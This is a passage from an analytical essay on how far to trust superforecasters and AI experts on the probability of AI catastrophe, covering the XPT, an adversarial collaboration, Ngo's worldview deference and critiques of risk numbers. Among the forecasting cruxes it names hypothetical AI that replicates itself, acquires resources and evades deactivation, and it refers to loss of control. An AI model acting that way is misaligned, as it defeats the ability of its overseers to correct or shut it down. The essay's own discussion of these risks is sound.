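Critics call this position circular because Larsen judges the superforecasters' reasoning about AI by his own view of good reasoning, which differs from theirs. He accepts that he is judging their arguments by his own standards but denies that this is circular. He says that arguing well is one proper reason to defer to someone, and that he has no other way to judge whether they do. The other three grounds could still give him a reason to defer if superforecasters met them.

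This is a fair answer, but it leaves the evidence from his conversations quite weak. Suppose Larsen would find the superforecasters' arguments poor 95% of the time if they were wrong about AI. If they were right, his picture of AI would be mistaken, and he might still find their arguments poor 80% of the time. Finding them poor then multiplies the odds that they're wrong by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The same verdict from a judge with no view of AI, who would find correct arguments poor only 20% of the time, could multiply the odds by almost five. Larsen's case therefore depends more on the superforecasters' record on AI, which other people can check.

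### What happened when the two sides argued

If arguments are a better guide than reputations, people who exchange them at length should tend to agree more. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) mostly didn't come to agree more, even the most active ones, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuading others.

Participants who commented on the results blamed the format as well as the arguments. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants debated mostly in written comments. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Another suspected that the team structure had made both sides more stubborn.

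Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a second attempt that dealt with many of these problems. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants worked on it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The other 11 were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

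The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with experts from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it led to human extinction or to a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

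| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The median concerned participant's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Little of this modest narrowing came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, they said. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the project, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

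### The questions that divided them

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Almost all of those they tested would have an answer by 2030. A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way and a large effect on people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there's a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't, so she expects to learn a fair amount from the answer.

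A question very like Alice's brought the two sides closest together. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

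Even so, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned person and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. If METR did find these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more. The expected narrowing comes mostly from the chance that METR finds nothing alarming and the concerned person becomes slightly less worried.

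Some events that people often argue about, such as faster economic growth by 2030 or a legal requirement to test AI systems, made no difference to the median participant on either side. The most informative question for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If the median superforecaster raised their estimate of AI extinction to at least 5%, the median sceptic would go up to 1%. If three out of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. (One of the five was Paul Christiano, who hardly sounded reassured in November 2026.)

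This seems to conflict with the idea that arguments screen off authority, because participants had studied the arguments for weeks and still expected to learn more from their peers' opinions than from almost any event on the list. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted people would indicate important new evidence. If so, participants would be using their peers' opinions as a summary of arguments that nobody has made yet, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's account.

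### Why so few people changed their minds

The two sides seem to have understood each other. These sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as their opponents and could list most of the other side's main arguments, and most participants were satisfied with the other group. The sceptics therefore don't fit the description given by a former Metaculus employee, who commented on Larsen's argument that professional forecasters often knew almost nothing about the case for AI risk and weren't interested in it.

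The sceptics may still have missed the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that this argument didn't appear in the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If extinction takes five independent failures with a 50% chance each, its probability is about 3%. If survival takes five independent successes with an 80% chance each, the probability of extinction is about 67%. Both sides can multiply correctly and still reach very different probabilities, because they disagree about what happens by default.

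Another commenter thought the arguments for high risk weren't good enough, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade a group of intelligent people with excellent records. The commenter added that superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety have a lot invested in the danger being real. But the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the AI specialists either, and a reader who gives one failure more weight than the other must already trust one group more.

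How the researchers chose participants probably explains part of the result. The sceptics had stayed below 1% through months of debate in the XPT, so they were unlikely to include anyone the usual arguments could easily persuade. The researchers chose the concerned participants partly because they could present the case for concern clearly, and such people have usually considered the objections already. There's also a limit to how much a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

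It's hard to say how much change in beliefs would be normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these researchers had run experiments together, but forecasters can't test predictions about 2100 that way.

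The two sides may also have started from different assumptions. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in real disputes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, and they were more willing than the sceptics to trust arguments with many steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses discussions of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces the dispute over existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect rather than to moral values.

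The longer-term forecasts support this explanation. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) cites this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real danger.

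Estimates of 0.12% and 20% for the same risk can't both be good, even though two people with different starting assumptions may disagree without either reasoning badly. At least one group was badly wrong after weeks of study and help from its opponents. Readers who have spent a weekend on the arguments should therefore assume that they miss closer to 40% of the flaws than 5%. At that rate, the speaker's track record still matters a great deal.

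## The case for deferring to whole worldviews instead of single probabilities

Averaging the superforecasters' 2% with the AI experts' 12% doesn't tell a reader what to do. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, AI researcher Richard Ngo (2022) argues that people who defer should adopt other people's plans rather than average their probabilities. He had worked out the idea a month earlier in an online argument with Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety. The argument began in response to Ben Garfinkel's post on Yudkowsky's forecasting record.

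Ngo thinks other people are most useful for pointing out which ideas to take seriously. Nobody can examine every possible idea about AI's future, so someone who often finds important ones is valuable even if they are too sure of them. He therefore thinks people should defer more to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than to almost anyone else's, but discount Yudkowsky's confidence.

The exact probability often makes little difference to a plan. If someone thinks there's a 90% chance of advanced nanotechnology within a decade and the right figure is 50%, they will probably recommend working on its safety either way.

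### What goes wrong when people average probabilities

Ngo gives the example of a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. On worldview A, she will probably get in but regret going. On worldview B, she will probably be rejected but would love it there. Suppose A gives her a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if she goes, and B gives the reverse. Both imply a 9% chance that she gets in and is happy. If she averages each probability across the worldviews, she gets 50% for admission and 50% for happiness. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both, much higher than the 9% from either worldview.

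A funder could make the same mistake by adopting Yudkowsky's estimate of how much AI matters but not his estimate of how much money can help, which Ngo believes is very low.

The student could avoid the problem by averaging only the two final answers, both 9%. Ngo thinks people rarely do this, and it's harder when worldviews measure success differently. Suppose a donor gives a worldview 1% of the weight, but a project is worth 10,000 units on that worldview. The project then scores 100 in the average and easily beats one worth a single unit on the worldview with the other 99%. The donor could rescale the values to vary equally on every worldview, but the result would depend on how finely they divide the options. "Go to Paris this weekend" could count as one plan or as a dozen, one for each train and flight.

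Accurate worldviews can also lead to poor decisions. Someone who never believes extreme claims will be right nearly every time, but the rare extreme claim that turns out to be true may matter more than all the rest.

### How the procedure works

Ngo counts ideologies, scientific theories and individual people's outlooks as worldviews, as long as one can work out what each implies without consulting the others. He thinks good, coherent ones are rare. Experts usually have a coherent view of their own subject, but their views often become incoherent outside it, as when machine learning researchers discuss artificial general intelligence or economists discuss which causes to fund. Ngo gives Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of 15% or 20%, partly because he sees so few good alternatives.

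His procedure has three steps:

1. Give each worldview a weight based on how useful its advice has been.
2. Work out separately what each worldview recommends, and which decisions matter most on it.
3. Combine the recommendations into one plan, giving each worldview the most influence over the decisions that matter most on it.

The last step resembles a proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) for an imagined parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

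Suppose one worldview's delegate has 30 votes to cast across ten decisions, and another's has 70. If both spread their votes evenly, the first delegate has a 30% chance of winning each decision. If the first delegate instead puts all 30 votes on one decision, where the second has only 7, the first delegate's chance of winning it rises to 30/37, or 81%. The second delegate then wins the other nine for certain, and can expect to win about 9.2 decisions in total instead of 7. Both do better only because they care about different things. If both cared about the same decision above all, they would put all their votes there, and the first delegate's chance of winning it would go back to 30%.

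Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's delegate wouldn't win the whole budget for preventing pandemics, but might win some of the teaching time for the most promising new AI safety researchers. Voting on each question separately could produce decisions that make no sense together. Negotiation avoids this. Ngo admits, though, that nobody knows how best to run it and that perfect bargaining would require the delegates to understand each other very well. But people turn to the procedure because they lack that understanding. He replies that most people have a good intuitive sense of a fair compromise.

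One reader of the essay objected that Ngo treats worldviews as black boxes. The reader argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so people can often combine them by finding out what those claims are and when they hold. Ngo agreed that this works better for anyone with the time to do it.

### Grading advice instead of predictions

Ngo would ideally weight people by how well their past recommendations would have worked for someone in the reader's position. He imagines that the futurist Ray Kurzweil correctly foresaw that computing power would drive AI progress, but only because he believed that everything is predetermined. Kurzweil's forecasts would be excellent, but he would have no idea which actions make a difference.

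Good predictions are still evidence of good advice, and they help distinguish it from luck, since history runs only once and a bad plan can turn out well. But Ngo would give more credit for predictions that were surprising and roughly right than for precise calibration. A thinker who says 90% about claims that come true 45% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Under Ngo's approach, this thinker could still deserve a lot of influence.

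He also suspects that some well-calibrated people have few ideas of their own and mostly report what others think.

### Ngo's example

Ngo and Shah discussed a hypothetical organisation to help Yudkowsky work more effectively. Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research were right. He supposed that Yudkowsky would put the chance of this at 90%, while he put it at 10%. Someone who deferred completely to Yudkowsky would then value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who deferred completely to Ngo.

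Ngo thought the realistic choice was much narrower. A reader could halve Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight, and give Ngo's 10% the rest:

0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The project is worth 0.1 on Ngo's view alone and about 0.2 with this deference. He considers a factor of two negligible in a field as uncertain as AI safety, where it would rarely turn a rejected grant into an accepted one. Without the halving, the value with deference would be 0.34.

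Shah called Ngo's method a crazy way to work out cost-effectiveness. If one person gives a 70% chance that supporters of deworming pills are right and another gives 50%, the method allows their estimates of deworming's value to differ by a factor of only 1.4. It gives the chance that a project rests on true claims but leaves out how much better the project is than alternatives, such as giving poor families cash. Ngo replied that people should make such comparisons within a worldview and divide resources between worldviews.

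### Why Shah thinks the numbers matter

Shah thought Ngo's view suited researchers, who need new ideas, better than people who have to make decisions now. A funder deciding whether to move nearly all its pandemic money to AI needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that probability, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity helps only in the one case in 10,000 where AI wouldn't have wiped us out anyway, so the work's value falls by a factor of 10,000. Shah's own probability of doom was below 50%, which reduces the value by less than half. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's considered view was nearer 95%, but even that would reduce the value by a factor of 20.

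Choosing reading for newcomers to AI safety raised a similar problem. Shah thought a representative set of existing papers had a better than 50% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance below 1%.

These huge gaps exist only between people who defer completely and people who don't defer at all. If a funder gives 30% weight to a 99.99% chance of doom and 70% to a 50% chance, their estimate of the chance that humanity survives AI falls from 50% to 35%, and pandemic work loses less than a third of its value. This supports Ngo's claim that moderate deference changes little.

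An extreme view can dominate an average when it makes something look *more* valuable. Shah guessed, again from second-hand figures, that Yudkowsky would value the organisation in Ngo's example at 1,000 times all other alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Shah would value it at a tenth or a hundredth of that research. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. But if he had, a funder who gave his estimate 30% of the weight would get an average of about 300 times the value of that other research. Fixed budgets protect against this because a worldview assigned 30% of the money doesn't get a larger share when its estimates are higher.

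Shah pointed out that the weights also matter, since raising a worldview's share from 10% to 20% doubles what its supporters can do. Ngo answered that AI alignment in 2022 couldn't make good use of more money, and that people should mostly act on strong views of their own. Shah replied that the weights would also affect where newcomers train and what the community uses its political influence for.

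Another commenter said that a factor of two in a probability is crucial in nuclear policy, where every strategy might cause a war. If a policy has a 40% chance of preventing a war and a 30% chance of provoking one, halving the first figure to 20% reverses the decision. Ngo thought that people trying to do good in AI alignment should avoid choices this close. Governments often have to make such choices, though donors can often avoid them.

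Shah's last objection was that past recommendations are very hard to grade. He gave rough marks out of ten to three ways of choosing an adviser:

| Evidence about the adviser | How easy it is to judge | How well it predicts future impact |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence of their worldview | 3 | 2 |
| Results of past recommendations | 1 | 7 |

Ngo rated coherence a 5 as a predictor of impact, and calibrated probabilities only a 2. He also found past advice easier to judge than Shah did. He said Yudkowsky's main effect was to get people to start technical work on AI alignment much earlier, which both men considered good. Shah agreed that Yudkowsky's overall effect was probably positive, but he didn't know how many people would have done this work anyway, or how many machine learning researchers had dismissed the risk because Yudkowsky put them off.

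Ngo concedes that a worldview's advice can be much harder to check than its predictions. If a worldview yields advice about a dozen careers, a person who enters only one never learns how good the rest of the advice was, but could much more easily check predictions about all twelve.

### Where they agreed

Shah eventually restated Ngo's view as a rule: choose a panel of people, weight them by how good they seem, and divide resources among the policies they advocate. He called this reasonable and accepted that most of his earlier calculations made little sense under it. Ngo said he objected only to making deference depend much on exact probabilities, and had never denied that it matters to people making decisions now.

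They also agreed that nobody should choose whom to follow by calculating Brier scores, and that the quality of people's past advice would be a better guide than the accuracy of their beliefs if we could measure it well. Ngo was happy for people to examine beliefs as long as they remembered that beliefs were a proxy for good advice. They still disagreed about how much the weights matter.

### Compromise in practice

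Some large donors already divide money between worldviews. Ngo's main example in *Meta-rationality and frames* (2023) is Open Philanthropy, which sets separate budgets for different worldviews, such as those focused on animal welfare and AI risk.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), find this kind of division attractive but show where it fails. They imagine Jane, who gives equal weight to a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes having children. If she splits her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the donations cancel out. Buying malaria nets would be better than this split on both theories, though it is not the best option on either. Kaczmarek and colleagues recommend bargaining between the theories, which can find such compromises. Someone who divides money between speeding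 up AI and slowing it down faces the same problem, because the two efforts work against each other.

Simple division also gives no answer when people must choose between two options. Ngo thinks this mostly happens in artificial examples, because real decisions usually offer many options. But a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous training run may have very few.

*AI 2027* argues that AI could transform the world within a decade, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change, like that brought by electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call both positions coherent worldviews and warn that mixing them could produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. They care more about finding common ground on policy than about agreeing on beliefs.

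In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), all six authors from the two sides supported independent safety audits and more technical expertise in government, and opposed letting current AI systems control critical infrastructure on their own. They didn't need to agree on a probability of catastrophe first. However, they mostly listed measures that both sides already liked. They didn't have to divide a budget or decide whose worldview deserved more weight, and track records would matter for those decisions.

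### Track records return as weights

Ngo's approach still relies on track records, since its first step is to grade each worldview's past advice. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a mathematical reason why predictions should affect the weights too. They study *Pareto-optimal* compromises, meaning those for which no other plan is better for one person, by that person's own estimate, without being worse for someone else.

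In one example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to an even split, but a robot that gives their interests fixed weights can't offer it.

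Critch and Russell prove that under any Pareto-optimal plan, each person's weight must change according to

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to what happened

If Alice and Bob start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's interests now count nine times as much as Bob's. A reader would use the same arithmetic to shift trust between superforecasters and AI experts after a series of AI test results, but for Alice and Bob it changes their influence over a decision instead of the reader's beliefs.

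The rule gives overconfident people much less weight. Suppose one person says 90% about ten independent claims, another says 50%, and five come true. The first person's weight falls by a factor of about 165 relative to the second's. Ngo avoids this by correcting for overconfidence before assigning the weight, as when he halved Yudkowsky's 90%. But to know whether to halve it or cut it by a tenth, a reader has to check how often such confident claims have come true, so the track record affects both the correction and the weight.

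Critch and Russell's theorem applies to people who know each other's beliefs and agree on a plan before the evidence arrives. A reader choosing among AI forecasters hasn't made such an agreement, and the theorem doesn't determine what the starting weights should be.

Ngo later gave predictions a more formal role in *Frames in context* (2023), where he suggests that worldviews could gain a kind of wealth from good predictions and decisions, which would then give them influence. The further a prediction beat the prevailing forecast, the more wealth the worldview would gain. This would help when records are hard to compare, such as those of an economist who accurately forecasts the effects of many climate policies and an environmentalist who makes a few big predictions. But it requires a record of what most people expected at the time, which is often missing for old remarks about AI.

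To judge whether advice was good, readers also have to judge some of the arguments about AI. Ngo and Shah could agree that starting alignment research early was good because both already took the danger seriously. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% might think the same researchers should have worked on pandemics instead.

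## The case for giving little weight to any probability of AI catastrophe

Ngo wanted decisions to depend less on exact probabilities of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all.

They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events, and they accept that companies may find forecasts of AI catastrophe helpful. Their concern is with governments. Unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation. A government that banned the open release of AI models would have to justify the ban to everyone who benefits from those models, and it couldn't do so just by citing a forecaster's 10%.

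### Past cases, theory and judgement

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of a *reference class* of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems and not the future ones people fear.

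A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know roughly how frequency falls as energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. AI catastrophe depends on technological progress and governance, which nobody can model this way. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need from the number of computations in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this method far shakier than those about asteroids, and the method doesn't measure the risk of losing control of AI.

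Without a theory, a forecaster can split the argument into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) assigns a probability to each premise and multiplies them. He put the risk by 2070 at more than 10%. But he warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. Someone who assigns 80% to every premise gets 51% with three premises and 26% with six, even if both versions describe the same events.

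Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the 75th-percentile AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

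The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. They gave much lower estimates if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. According to the paper, AI researchers' answers would probably not vary this much, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

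Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most forecasters share an upward bias, which averaging their guesses wouldn't remove. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and a high estimate can signal commitment to AI safety. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but a reader who only wants to know how large the risk is has to consider errors in both directions.

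### How a good score can hide a tenfold error

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still cite their record as a reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take this seriously, because skill at predicting elections tells us little about aliens. They think AI catastrophe is also too unlike anything forecasters have been tested on.

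Rare events would be a problem even if the questions were similar enough. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many independent disasters and another gives 0.1%. Each time a disaster fails to happen, the odds that the second forecaster is the better guide rise by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After *n* questions without a disaster, the odds have risen by

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ

This reaches 20 to 1 only when *n* is about 330. A single disaster would shift the odds by a factor of 10 in the other direction, cancelling the evidence from about 250 questions without one. Even if 0.1% is exactly right, there's a 28% chance of at least one disaster in 330 questions.

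The number of questions depends heavily on how small the probabilities are:

| The two forecasts | Questions without a disaster needed for 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|
| 12% and 2% | 28 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 112 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 331 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 3,327 |

The first two rows are the XPT medians for AI catastrophe and extinction by 2100. A few dozen questions would be enough to separate the groups on catastrophe, but they would have to be about independent events that resembled it, which may be hard to find.

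The error barely changes a forecaster's Brier score. If no disaster happens, a forecaster who says 1% each time scores worse than one who says 0.1% by about 0.0001 per question, or 0.033 in total over 330 questions. Saying 70% instead of 76% for a single ordinary event that happens worsens the total by about as much. A forecaster could therefore overestimate every rare disaster tenfold and still get a better total score than the other by being slightly more accurate on elections.

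Narayanan and Kapoor use a more extreme example. Forecaster F always gives the true probability, and so does forecaster G, except that G never goes below 1%. They calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion questions to be 95% sure of outscoring G under the Brier score, and a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. These figures are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same ones, most of that luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, about 1,000 of them on events with a true probability below 1%. That is still far more than anyone has on disasters.

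They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of the risk has a reason to say more than 0%. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a risk is negligible, but thinks there's a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, gets the best expected score by saying 1%. This hardly seems inflated, because 1% is also the figure they should use to decide how much to spend on preventing the disaster.

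Ezra Karger, research director of the institute that ran the XPT, agrees that rare events are a serious gap. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), he says there is very little research on whether people can forecast them accurately. If researchers asked about many one-in-a-billion events, probably none would happen, and nobody would learn whether 1% or one in a million had been the better answer. He adds that the truth may lie outside the range superforecasters and experts gave.

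### Whether every decision implies a probability

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people assessing AI risk, those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement, and that they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

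Suppose a safety rule would cost $500 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe *p* satisfies

*p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $500 billion

which means that *p* has to be above 5%. A government that rejects the rule on cost grounds is acting as if the risk is lower than that. The AI experts' 12% in the XPT would favour the rule and the superforecasters' 2% would not. If the rule cost only $100 billion, the threshold would be 1% and both groups' numbers would favour it. Karger recommends using the forecasts this way, by checking whether a decision stays the same under either group's estimate and being less confident in it if it doesn't.

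Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this kind of calculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a policy's effects are as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe, and that a policy could even raise the risk. If the rule did so by concentrating AI in a few companies and making society more fragile, no value of *p* would justify it. They also doubt that anyone can measure the harm of restricting people's freedom for reasons they could reasonably reject. A government might turn down the rule on those grounds while believing that the risk is well above 5%, just as a jury may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty. So we can't always infer a probability from a decision. But the jury still has to judge whether guilt is likely enough to convict, and a government that sets a high standard of evidence has to judge whether the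 evidence meets it.

### Uncertainty isn't safety

The same 2025 essay calls a catastrophe from misaligned AI a *speculative* risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Early that year, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth, and later measurements effectively ruled out an impact. According to the essay, nuclear war is different because further observation can't remove most of the uncertainty about it.

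*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, with the blogger Scott Alexander, replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the lower-quartile estimate for a nuclear war before 2050 was 16% and the upper-quartile estimate was 40%. The reply also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the danger that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of it. These points show that the line between speculative and ordinary risks is blurred, but not that probabilities of AI catastrophe are as good as those of nuclear war, since the gap between estimates was a factor of 2.5 on Metaculus and at least 100 in the XPT.

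The AI Futures Project's more serious worry is that people who are very uncertain will act as if they were sure of being safe. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander had already named the mistake of reasoning that because nobody can predict what will happen, it'll be fine. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a severe COVID-19 pandemic was unlikely because the forecasts relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The project acknowledges that other alarms came to nothing, like the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that people act on their best guess.

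Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, though they don't claim that everything will be fine and they want governments to prepare. One reader asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if uncertainty weakens the claims on both sides. The reader accepted that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and thought such policies should also have to help if it's high.

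### What numbers add to words

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of Metaculus points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make estimates, using words like "negligible". Hickman thinks such words hide disagreement because people interpret them so differently. Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, makes a similar point about space travel. Humans are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would need new physics. He adds that a probability doesn't have to indicate how much someone knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of heads, and listeners can ask how much evidence supports the number.

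Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. The slip helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

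However, people also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The word "doom" adds to the confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power. Numbers help most when people agree on the event and will do the arithmetic, which is more likely in a debate between forecasters than in a legislature.

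### Whether unreliable numbers can still rank risks

Governments can't prepare equally for everything, so they need to know roughly which dangers are largest. Hickman argues that speculative estimates of bigger dangers help more with this than a solid estimate of a very unlikely asteroid impact. Forecasters may also agree more about which dangers are largest than about how likely they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put total existential risk by 2100 at about 17%, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. The XPT's experts gave a much lower total for extinction, but AI still made up about half of it.

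The ranking holds only if forecasters make similar errors about every risk. If Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high and the others were right, AI's share of the total would fall from 60% to 13%. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI estimates are unusually likely to be inflated, so they have little reason to accept the ranking. Yet they also say that anyone who must use the XPT's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. This seems inconsistent with their view that nobody can measure forecasters' skill on such questions.

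### Resilience instead of prediction

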